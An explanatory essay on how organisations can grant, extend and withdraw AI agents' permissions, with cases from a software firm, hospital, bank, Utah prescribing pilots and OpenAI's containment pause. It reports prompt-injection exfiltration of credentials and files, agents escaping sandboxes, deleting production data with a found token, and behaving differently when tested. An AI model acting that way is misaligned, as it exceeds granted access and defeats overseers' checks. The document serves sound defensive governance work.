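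The theory can't replace an estimate of losses. It leaves out financial loss, and it treats reading a record and deleting it as zero distance apart because both concern the same resource. It also depends on an accurate map of the company and its rules. It works best as an extra check for organisations with several connected agents.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) combines gates with trade-offs. An agent may act alone only if the probability that all requirements hold reaches a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. This approach suits requirements that software has to infer, such as whether a customer's email amounts to consent. A company might accept 95% confidence before the agent changes a delivery date but require 99.9% before it closes an account. The approach would not suit requirements that the organisation can check directly, such as whether a contract exists.

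### A software firm's coding agent

A software firm with 12 employees wants an agent to fix bugs and propose changes to its product. OpenAI describes a similar agent that finds instructions in a repository to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. Rules in the repository block both changes, and the agent can propose a fix but can't merge it into the product.

If the repository contains no personal data, the firm faces few legal obstacles. Its security can be modest, provided the repository keeps a full history and someone can revoke the agent's access. The task may be complex, but tests and a developer check the result, and a bad proposal wastes perhaps an hour. The effects the firm could not undo are a leak of its code and the misuse of a live credential, like the one the PocketOS agent found.

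The firm should let the agent read one repository, run tests in a sandbox that can fetch only approved packages, and submit proposals on a separate branch. The repository should block the agent from merging, deploying or altering security tests. Files the agent can open must not contain live credentials. A developer must read each proposal before the firm's build server runs it with deployment keys, because unreviewed code could otherwise use those keys.

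If the firm finds customer data or keys in the repository, it should withhold access until it has removed them. If developers start merging the agent's proposals unread, the agent is in effect changing the product by itself, and the firm should limit it to as many proposals as the developers can review. Reverting the code isn't enough because, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out, a revert doesn't retract a release.

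### A hospital's appointment agent

A US hospital wants a supplier's agent to read patients' records and fill cancelled slots by moving other patients' appointments. The supplier must first sign the contract that HIPAA requires, however much the agent would save.

IMDA gives rescheduling a meeting as an example of an easily reversed action, but warns that wrong medical appointments may affect patients' health. Restoring a calendar entry takes seconds but doesn't undo a three-week delay in treatment. The task has few steps, but the calendar may omit much of what makes a date suitable, such as the need for a scan before the consultation. A hospital should therefore decide for each type of appointment whether an agent may reschedule it.

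For one outpatient clinic, the hospital should let the agent see appointment times, contact details and the range of acceptable dates a clinician has set for each patient. The agent may offer a new slot within that range, and the booking system should keep the old slot until the patient accepts. The agent should not be able to read clinical notes, cancel appointments, or move urgent referrals or courses of treatment. Staff must be able to list and reverse all the agent's changes, and patients must be able to reach a person by phone.

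If clinicians don't have time to set the date ranges, the agent should only draft suggestions for booking staff. If a move within the permitted range still delays someone's care, the hospital should stop the agent from handling that type of appointment until staff understand why the delay happened.

### A bank's payment agent

A bank in the EU wants an agent to match its suppliers' invoices with purchase orders and release the payments. Staff can correct a wrong match, but the bank may not be able to recover a released payment. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that should require human approval.

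*Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring agents' risks, gives the top impact score of 10 to an agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. Releasing payments probably belongs near the top too. The business owner sets the score and the chief risk officer countersigns it, which is sensible because an owner who wants the savings has a reason to underestimate the risk.

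Separation of duties is mandatory here, so even excellent matching doesn't justify letting the agent release payments it has prepared. The bank must also comply with DORA, which includes having a way to keep paying suppliers if the agent becomes unavailable.

The bank should let the agent read invoices, orders and supplier records, log which of them match, and prepare payments. It should not let the agent release payments or edit supplier records. The payment system may release a payment automatically if an employee has confirmed delivery, the invoice is unpaid, the supplier's bank details haven't changed for 90 days and the amount is below 2,000. Automatic payments should stop at 25,000 a day, and a person should release all other payments. If finance staff who don't supervise the agent reconcile the accounts every five working days, at most 125,000 should be paid out wrongly before they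 have a chance to notice. These limits are invented, and a real bank would set its own according to the loss it could accept.

The automatic checks are useful only if the agent can't change the records they rely on. If the bank later lets a second agent update suppliers' bank details from suppliers' emails, the two agents together could send money to a fraudster, so the bank should suspend automatic release. If the money comes from customers' accounts, the bank should require a person to release every payment, because customers would bear the first loss. If reconciliation changes from weekly to monthly, the same daily limit would allow about four times the loss, so the bank should lower the limit.

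## The argument for starting with narrow access

The software firm, the hospital and the bank would all start their agents with less access than the agents could use. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for assessing companies' agents, similarly recommends that most companies begin with agents that only retrieve and summarise approved information, or that prepare actions for a person to approve. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in agents doing more, also suggests that a team still gaining confidence in an agent should limit it to a clearly defined purpose and expand its access as the team gathers evidence that the limits work.

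The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. An organisation cannot know beforehand how an agent will behave in its own systems.
2. Narrow access limits the loss while the organisation finds out.
3. What the organisation learns bears on whether wider access would be safe.
4. Widening access later costs less than repairing harm, or than withdrawing access that others have come to depend on.

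The argument for starting with narrow access assumes that tests cannot predict an agent's behaviour well enough for the organisation to grant the right access on the first day. It also assumes that narrow access limits losses and that widening it later is not very expensive, since otherwise a narrow start would bring little except delay. Finally, it assumes that an agent's record with a few permissions reveals something about how it would use more, which depends on the evidence the organisation collects.

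### Predicting what an agent will do

Developers can't predict everything a model will do by inspecting it. They mostly test it on selected inputs, so some failures appear only after deployment, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). Connecting agents to one another and to people adds effects that testing each agent alone can't reveal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

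Companies may not know much about the agents they already run. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products. Of these, 63% had little confidence that updating the model improved their product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can predict a new model's misbehaviour to some extent. The researchers, at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared these forecasts with the new model's behaviour after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.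 The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

Most tests do worse than this, but some errors were much larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate for that model than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real environment. Tools that depend on the state of other systems are especially hard to simulate, and agents rely on such tools far more than chatbots do.

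Even a fivefold error could make a forecast useless for deciding on access. In the earlier example, an agent that could cause a loss of 5 million was worth deploying only if the yearly probability of a serious failure was below 3.6%. If a forecast of 1% could be wrong by a factor of five either way, the true probability could be from 0.2% to 5%, so the company still wouldn't know whether to go ahead.

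Simulation also needs recordings of past work. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from public conversations were weaker but still informative, but those conversations don't contain a particular company's mistakes. The PocketOS agent did its damage with a token it found in an unrelated file, and a supplier's tests would be very unlikely to include that file. An organisation could collect its own recordings from an agent with narrow access and replay them with later models, but it would have to deploy that first agent before it had those recordings.

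Nobody can predict everything an AI agent will attempt, but an organisation can be much surer of what its own systems will block. For example, a database will reject edits from an agent with a read-only credential.

### How far narrow access limits the loss

Enforced limits reduce losses even when the organisation is wrong about the agent. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that finds gaps in a company's data and can start "backfill" jobs to fill them. A badly chosen job could corrupt other data that depends on the result. The agent can run the whole process, but a supervisor approves the consequential steps. In a narrower version, the agent only recommends repairs and people carry them out, so a wrong diagnosis can damage data only if someone acts on it.

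Starting with narrow access does not protect an organisation if the agent's access is wider than the organisation believes. PocketOS gave its agent a routine job in a staging environment, which looked like a narrow task.

Even read access can lead to a leak that nobody can reverse, though many organisations start with it because reading changes nothing. In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work and asked them to run it in Claude Code. A request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address was hidden among the steps. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, nothing marked it as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the leak.

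An agent that can read a whole customer archive and search the web could do much more harm than one that can edit a single support ticket but cannot send anything out. An organisation should decide what access to grant first by considering the worst harm the agent could cause with it, which sometimes means allowing a small edit before a large search.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI for running computer services, advises that an agent's first actions should be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. If an agent restarts stalled programs 50 times a week, the organisation soon learns how often it picks the wrong one, and each mistake does little harm. An agent that prepares the annual accounts gives the organisation only one result a year to learn from.

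### Wide freedom inside a sandbox

An organisation could instead restrict where the agent works and let it do almost anything there. Inside a sandbox, the agent could install software, delete files and try many approaches without asking anyone. Anthropic offers a container for Claude Code that lets the agent run unattended, reasoning that an agent confined this way can be supervised less closely.

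Letting an agent work in a sandbox is a form of narrow access if nothing it does there can affect anything outside. At the lowest of the five levels in *CAGE-1*, an agent works only in a sandbox, with no access to live systems or sensitive data and no tools that change anything real. The agent that converted 2,000 scripts on a disposable copy would come close to this level. An organisation can check whether a sandbox is isolated enough by asking what harm would remain if the agent did as much damage as it could and someone then deleted the sandbox.

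In many products, some harm would remain. Claude Cowork's sandbox includes the folders its user has shared, so the agent could ruin the only copy of a document. Data can also leave through its connections. Someone outside the company reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in a shared folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Cowork needs to connect to that service. Anthropic has since blocked requests that use any key except the session's own, and it now treats approving a destination as permitting everything that can be done there.

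An agent may also find a way out that nobody intended. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

Even a secure sandbox only postpones some risks, because useful results have to leave it. A script that an agent wrote in isolation can damage live data once a developer runs it outside the sandbox, so someone has to check it first. A sandbox also limits what the agent can achieve. Claude's chat service runs code in temporary containers that have no access to the user's files, and Anthropic acknowledges that this limits both the damage the service can do and how useful it can be. An organisation that wants an agent to resolve customers' complaints will eventually have to connect it to real customer records.

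### The price of widening access later

Starting with narrow access means giving up some of the agent's benefit for a while. Suppose an agent would save a company 200,000 a year, but saves at only half that rate during 12 weeks of restricted access. The restriction costs about 23,000. The table shows how likely a serious early failure would have to be for the narrow start to pay for itself, assuming it would prevent that failure. The figures are invented.

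| Loss from a serious failure | Probability at which a narrow start pays for itself |
|---|---|
| 5 million | About 0.5% |
| 500,000 | About 5% |
| 20,000 | Never, because the delay costs more than the failure |

Starting with narrow access and widening it later therefore makes sense for agents that could do serious harm, but not for many that couldn't. If an agent's worst mistake would waste an afternoon, the company might as well grant the access at once. A narrow start also makes little sense for a one-off job that would finish before the trial ended.

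Repairing the damage an agent causes can cost far more than the agent would have saved, and the harm may extend beyond the organisation that granted the access. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that an agent wiped out months of important data at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A report in the AI Incident Database describes the resulting 30-hour outage as a crisis for PocketOS's customers too.

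Withdrawing access can be difficult even if nothing has gone wrong, because other work comes to depend on it. In the six agencies' procurement scenario, other agents relied on the procurement agent's outputs, so narrowing its access could have disrupted their work as well. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence on particular models. Teams fit their prompts and tests to one model's behaviour, and a newer model can break the workflow, so some teams keep the old one running alongside it. Teams wary of switching to a better model will probably be even less willing to give up a permission.

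### Broad access first and restrictions later

Some organisations do the opposite, granting broad access first and planning to restrict it later. They have a sensible reason, which is that it is hard to list in advance everything an agent will need. An organisation could record for a month which permissions the agent uses and then remove the rest, so that the final list is based on evidence instead of guesses.

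But organisations rarely restrict access later, Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara said in the interview with Zorz, because nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent. Nandakumara gives no figures for how often they do, but the explanation is plausible. The team using the agent sees the benefit of broad access every day, but nobody notices the incidents that restrictions prevent.

Organisations may restrict an agent's access only after an incident. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had an outage after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon says the cause was a misconfigured role, and that the same problem could have occurred with any tool or a manual action. It also says the outage affected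 one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer enquiries. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

Whichever account is right about the agent's role, someone had more access than Amazon intended. Amazon didn't require peer review for access to live systems until afterwards. In March, Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents that originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

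Amazon could absorb a small outage and learn from it, but a smaller company might not survive the incident that prompts its first restrictions. A company can find out what an agent needs by giving it broad access to a copy of the system filled with invented data and recording what the agent uses.

If the agent has to work on the live system, the company can make the broad permissions expire on a fixed date. OpenAI recommends time-limited permissions over ones with no end date. A team that wants to keep a permission past its expiry date has to ask for it again, so the permission lapses even if everyone forgets about it.

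### Views that would keep access narrow

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and put resilience and reversibility before efficiency. They have a good case. The agencies think gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, and they warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Also, if an agent disrupts a power supply, most of the harm falls on people who gained little from its efficiency.

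The agencies don't intend this caution to last forever. They recommend deploying agents in phases, with gradually increasing access and autonomy. They also describe how several agents and a person should jointly approve high-stakes actions, a safeguard that would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk tasks.

These recommendations are easier to reconcile if "low-risk" refers to the risk that remains once limits are enforced. A bank's agent that prepares payments but can't release them might then qualify. If "low-risk" instead describes the subject matter, the advice excludes most of the valuable work, however good the limits are. "Non-sensitive" is harder to read as depending on limits, because a hospital's appointment agent handles patients' information whatever its controls. Excluding that agent seems too strict if it sees only appointment times, contact details and permitted dates,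 but it makes sense to exclude an agent that could open every patient's notes.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue for a permanent limit on the autonomy of AI agents in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank AI systems on five levels by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it decides how to use a tool, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

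At every level of autonomy below the highest, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create functions that its developers never considered, and the guardrails may not cover them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control, and they find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify those risks. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

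The paper's argument rests on examples and reasoning, not on measured rates of harm. It also describes full autonomy in two ways. Its scale puts any agent that writes and runs code at the top, which now includes ordinary coding agents. Elsewhere it defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a secure sandbox is therefore fully autonomous on the scale but not under this definition.

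The second description makes the argument much stronger. It supports starting with narrow access, but it also implies that no evidence, including a good record, would justify giving an agent access without enforced limits. Mitchell and colleagues think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk, so their position allows most of the access an organisation is likely to consider.

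### The cost of not deploying

Anthropic makes the best case for moving faster. Within a year, it went from rejecting to routinely granting agents access that could take down an internal service. It argues that agents can now do a whole team's work, so organisations lose more from each month of restriction than they used to. This loss is easy to overlook because an incident log would include a customer whom an agent wrongly charged, but not a thousand customers who waited a week for a reply.

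Another problem with long trials is that suppliers replace their models every few months, so an organisation that spends half a year testing an agent may finish just as the agent's model becomes obsolete.

Anthropic earns money when customers use Claude for more work, and it gives no figure for how much more productive its developers have become. It is also cautious in practice. Claude Code could at first read files freely but needed approval to edit them, run commands or use the network. Anthropic added the sandbox and the automated check later. In April 2026 it judged the potential damage from another model, Claude Mythos Preview, too great to release it. Anthropic's conclusion also depends on being able to limit the damage. Its experience is therefore a good reason to keep the period of narrow access short, but a weak reason to skip it, especially at a company that didn't build the model.

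Models are also replaced quickly, which is a reason for caution because each new model may behave differently in the organisation's systems. The old model's good record may not apply to the new one, but a payment limit still works.

Competitors' rapid deployment of agents is poor evidence that deploying them quickly is beneficial. According to a press release carried by AAP, 90% of the more than 800 business decision-makers in an Economist Enterprise study said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. The release attributes this to competitive pressure and reports that 98% of organisations had already had a disruptive incident involving an agent. Rubrik, which supported the study, sells recovery products and benefits from alarming figures, but the figures give no evidence that the fastest companies did best.

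### Pilots too narrow to be useful

Tight limits can also push staff towards agents the company doesn't know about. If an employee gives one of those agents a customer's file, the official agent's limits won't protect the file. The company can reduce this risk by making the narrow agent useful and by answering requests for more access within days. Broad access might also keep staff from looking elsewhere, but it would expose the company to many of the same harms from the official agent.

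A narrow pilot may also save so little that managers cancel it before the agent can show its value, but the evidence from working agents is more encouraging. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in pilot or full use between April and November 2025. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams often deployed agents inside their own organisation first, where mistakes mattered less and people could watch more closely. Some interviewees said their agents were still ten times as fast as people, and 83% of respondents who had compared alternatives preferred the agent.

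These results probably make narrow agents look better than they are. The study looked for agents that had reached users, so it would have missed pilots that companies abandoned because they were useless. The speeds are also the teams' own estimates. Still, the study shows that an agent can be worth having without wide freedom.

A company can learn more from a pilot by limiting the number of cases instead of the number of steps the agent may take. If the agent reads every complaint but can't act on any, the company will learn little about how much time the agent could save. It could instead let the agent handle complaints about a single product from start to finish, with access only to those customers' orders and a payment system that caps refunds at 30 each and 300 a day. The company would then see how much time the agent saves over the whole process, and could lose at most 300 a day in wrong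 refunds. If the agent saves no time under these conditions, the company has little reason to give it more access.

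## When to extend an agent's permissions and when to withdraw them

Graduated autonomy means extending an agent's access and independence in stages, each conditional on evidence from the last. For example, an owner might raise an agent's refund limit after it has issued a few hundred small refunds without a mistake. Like the case for starting with narrow permissions, this approach assumes that an agent's record with a few permissions bears on whether it can safely have more. That assumption holds for only some extensions, and even then a clean record is usually weaker evidence than people expect.

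### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails at each task with probability p, and its failures are independent. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does complete n tasks without failing, the usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

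After 100 clean tasks, the organisation knows only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. After 500, it is probably below 0.6%. However long the clean run, the organisation can't rule out a rate that would produce an average of three failures in the next run of the same length. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, it needs about 30,000 clean ones, and more if the agent fails along the way:

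| Failures seen | Tasks needed to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| One | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| Two | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. But poor agents can also produce clean records. If a company runs 20 pilots with agents that each fail 3% of the time, there is a 62% chance that at least one agent completes 100 tasks without a failure, and that agent's owner is the one most likely to ask for more access. Restarting the count after every supposed fix has a similar effect, because even a bad agent will eventually complete a clean run by chance.

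The calculation also holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they catch a share s of failures, the bound rises to about 3/(s × n). Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a company's reviewers caught failures at that rate, 100 clean reviews would be compatible with a failure rate of 22%. A company should therefore test how many planted errors its reviewers catch before it counts their approvals as evidence.

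If a program can check the results, a company may be able to replay 30,000 recorded tasks in a night. This works for matching old invoices with old orders, but less well when the outcome depends on how a customer or another system would have responded.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In autumn 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the system serves adults, prescribes only topical treatments and does not cover severe acne. The company says the system can only choose from preapproved treatments, so its worst mistakes should be much milder than those of a system that could prescribe anything.

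For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. The system then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily, after the fact, up to the 500th patient. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample. (ASCO's wording could also mean 500 further patients, which would barely change the arithmetic.)

If the physicians object to none of the first 100 prescriptions, they would probably object to fewer than 3% of such prescriptions overall. That would be a useful check for gross errors before the system acts alone, but a first stage with no objections is unlikely. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96%, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100, and the chance of no disagreement would be under 2%. Many disagreements may be over which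 of two suitable creams to prescribe, so the pilot needs a definition of failure that separates these from a missed allergy. It also has to count the prescriptions that physicians correct. Otherwise, the system could get credit for 100 patients coming to no harm when a physician prevented harm by changing six prescriptions.

A clean record up to the 500th patient would lower the bound to 0.6%, provided the system stayed the same throughout. Rare harm could still easily go unseen. If one patient in 10,000 had a dangerous reaction, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing a case among 500. The bound for all patients also doesn't apply to each group within them. If only five of the first 100 had dark skin, a clean result for those five would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% in that group.

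The reviews measure whether physicians agree with a prescription, which they can judge the same day, but acne treatments usually take weeks to work. Because the stages are based on the number of patients rather than on time, the system could reach its 500th patient before many of the first 100 know whether the treatment helped. This is quite possible at the starting price of $4.99 a month reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

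The weekly sample is more useful for detecting a change for the worse than for proving safety. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week. If the failure rate rose to 5%, they would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure within four weeks. At 0.5%, the chance would be only one in three. They would also miss most individual mistakes, because most prescriptions would fall outside the sample.

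These three stages seem reasonable for a skin cream, because a physician can usually correct a poor choice the next day, and the list of permitted treatments limits the harm if nobody notices. The same stages would be a poor basis for letting a system start patients on a drug that can cause fatal reactions, even if its record were identical.

The largest change comes at patient 101, when the system is first allowed to act before anyone has checked its work, though its list of treatments stays the same. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a draft Utah law counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Daily review afterwards therefore doesn't count, however carefully a physician does it. The state published the draft for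 comment on 24 November, so the wording may change.

### When a good record does not carry over

Utah's earlier pilot shows how much an agent's record can change from one setting to another. A system from the company Doctronic has been renewing existing prescriptions there since January 2026. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Doctronic told regulators its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the system's renewal recommendations in the pilot's first five months. The rate of disagreement was therefore about 11 times as high in the pilot as in the urgent care cases.

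The two figures come from different tasks, the pilot's sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Some of the disagreements may also have been harmless. But differences like these are common between a supplier's test and a customer's use of a product, and a hospital relying on the 99.2% figure would have faced all of them.

Doctronic's pilot guards against one version of this problem. Physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, so a good record with blood pressure tablets doesn't let the system renew diabetes drugs without review. If they instead reviewed 250 prescriptions spread evenly over ten classes, each class would have only 25, and even with a clean record, the failure rate in each could still be about 11%.

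An agent's record is also weaker evidence after its model is updated, but the organisation can run the old cases through the new version and examine only those where the two versions decide differently. If 12 of 500 differ, staff have only 12 cases to check. This is possible only if the supplier gives notice of the change and keeps the old version available until the check is finished.

If an agent has ten tools, adding another creates ten new pairs of tools, and the agent's track record covers none of them. OpenAI recommends making tests of such combinations a main part of security testing.

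The 3/n bound assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, and attackers break that assumption. An agent may have read 10,000 emails without following a planted instruction only because nobody planted one. The organisation needs a separate record of deliberate attacks by people who change their approach when an attack fails. In the Doctronic pilot, testers who played this role found weaknesses, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Ordinary patients might never have exposed these weaknesses, though some will surely learn which answers get them the prescription they want.

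Evidence about an agent accumulates most slowly for its serious actions, where it is needed most. In the earlier example of an agent that looks after customer accounts, about 280 of its 300 daily actions only read a record or save a draft, while three close an account or send a file outside the company. The agent would complete 30,000 of the harmless actions in about 107 working days, but would take 40 years to complete 30,000 of the serious ones.

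An agent also needs a longer record before it takes actions whose failure would cost more. If a failure costs L, the expected loss per action could still be as high as 3L/n after n clean trials. Bringing that down to 1 would take 300 clean trials for a refund of 100, but 150,000 for a change of bank details that could misdirect 50,000. A company will rarely have 150,000 clean trials, so for serious actions it has to rely mainly on limits that cap the loss, and use the record to judge whether the agent is useful within those limits.

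The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that an agent may behave differently when it is being tested. A pilot can give the agent many clues that someone is checking, such as an instruction that mentions a reviewer or a tool called "submit for approval". How the agent behaves under review may then be a poor guide to how it will behave later.

The agencies recommend evaluating agents at different times, at different levels of autonomy, and with different tools and models. An organisation can also keep the agent's instructions and tools the same at every stage and have a separate system decide, without the agent seeing, whether an action waits for a person. If the agent proposes bad actions more often once the reviews stop, its earlier record was misleading. The agent may still be able to tell when it is being tested or reviewed, but an enforced limit works even if it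 can.

### A review before each extension

The six agencies want organisations to evaluate agents continuously and use the results to decide when to expand or reduce their access. OpenAI calls the decision point an "expansion gate". Before expanding an agent's access, the organisation should document how the agent could plausibly fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. Security staff should know what authority the change adds, confirm that someone approved it, and check that monitoring and recovery still work.

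Take the earlier example of an agent that resolves complaints about one product, with refunds capped at 30 each and 300 a day. Finance staff have rechecked a random 300 of its refunds and found no errors, and the team wants higher caps. A review could fit on one page:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the change add? | Refunds of up to 100 each and 1,000 a day, for the same product. Finance checks refunds every five working days, so wrong ones could reach 5,000 before anyone notices, up from 1,500 |
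| What did the company test? | The 300 small refunds, 200 recorded complaints involving larger sums, and 40 complaints containing false claims or planted instructions |
| Who approved it? | The manager who answers for refunds, and a security lead who tried to exceed the new caps and failed |
| How can the company undo it? | One setting restores the old caps. Staff have tried it, and it also holds refunds already in the queue. The new caps lapse after 60 days |

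The company should probably agree. Even if the agent handled all 200 larger complaints correctly, up to 1.5% of such refunds might still be wrong. At 1,000 a day, that would be an average loss of 15 a day. The caps limit the loss if a fraudster finds a weakness. Demanding a failure rate below one in 10,000 would delay the change for years, and the checks would cost more than the loss they prevented.

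The answer would be different if the team also wanted the agent to change customers' bank details, because none of the 540 cases tested that action. The company should also avoid changing the caps, the product range and the model in the same week. If errors then increased, nobody could tell which change had caused the increase.

Reviews like this can prevent a series of small extensions from adding up to access that nobody would have approved at once. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, health law professor Michelle Mello warns of such scope creep in healthcare, where people approve one use of AI and soon have far more of it than they envisioned. Each review should therefore compare the agent's proposed access with both its original and its current access.

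Utah's contract with Nolla Health places some limits on expansion. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company can't use its relief from state rules for any service outside its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. The arrangement ends after twelve months unless they extend it. It doesn't change federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions such as whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review. Even a long record of correct prescriptions wouldn't answer those questions, so a review of whether to expand the system's permissions has to check the legal conditions separately.

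Removing an approval step needs a review too, even if the agent's credentials don't change. It may well be more dangerous than granting a new credential, yet in many companies a supervisor can turn off approvals with one click, while a request for a new credential goes to the security team.

An agent's permissions don't have to grow. If an agent already saves most of the time it could by preparing payments for a person to release, the company gains little by letting the agent release them, however good its record.

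### Triggers for withdrawal

Organisations find it hard to restrict an agent that people depend on, so they should agree on the grounds for doing so when they grant the access. The six agencies recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. These are some triggers an organisation could use:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for restoring access |
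|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts something outside its task, even if a control blocks it | Suspend the tool involved | Staff understand the cause and have retested the case |
| Failures exceed the number the extension allowed for | Return to the previous stage | The agent builds a new record after the fix |
| The supplier changes the model or a tool | Keep the old version, or return to the previous stage | The new version passes a replay of recorded cases |
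| Logs, backups or the means of stopping the agent fail | Block all changes by the agent | Staff have repaired and tested them |
| An attacker may be controlling the agent | Stop the agent and revoke its credentials | The security team closes the incident |

Blocked attempts belong on the list because they show what the agent would have done without the limit. If an organisation counted only completed harm, an agent that a payment cap had stopped 50 times would have a perfect record.

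Withdrawing access takes much less evidence than extending it. Suppose a company believes that an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, and decides to withdraw access if it fails at least twice in a batch of 100. If the company is right about the failure rate, fewer than one in 200 batches will lead it to withdraw access. If the true rate is 5%, 96% of batches will. So 100 tasks can be enough to refute a claim that would have taken 3,000 tasks without a failure to establish. If an organisation could not tolerate a second failure of some kind, such as sending one patient's records to another, it should withdraw access after the first.

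The agencies also suggest giving agents trust scores that fall after anomalies. Like other weighted totals, a single score could hide two wrong payments among thousands of correct calendar entries. Separate counts for each type of action would avoid this.

Withdrawing permissions automatically also carries risks. An attacker who can't make an agent steal money might still plant instructions that make it attempt forbidden actions, so that the company's trigger shuts it down. Suspending one tool does less damage than suspending the whole agent. Staff also need a way to continue the work by hand, or managers will be tempted to ignore the trigger.

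Someone also needs the power to act when no automatic trigger applies. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* reports that the board called for an end to the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether prescription renewals met the standard of care. The state's AI office refused. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the office found that the system was operating safely and noted that physicians were still overseeing it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) calls each agreement a controlled test and says the state has no interest in any company's financial results.

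The office may have been right, since physicians were still checking every renewal. But the same office approved the test and decided whether to stop it, while the people with the most medical expertise could only write a letter. A company has the same problem if the team that gains from an agent is the only one that can suspend it. The company could let the security team or the owner of the affected data suspend access immediately, and require a joint decision to restore it.

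### OpenAI's autumn pause

OpenAI withdrew access from its own models in autumn 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

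OpenAI paused the whole class of models because one model had access it wasn't supposed to have. It didn't wait to see whether the model would do harm. That is the right response to a containment failure, because an organisation that finds one gap has reason to doubt its other limits. The pause gave staff time to check for other gaps, though it also stopped work that may have been safe.

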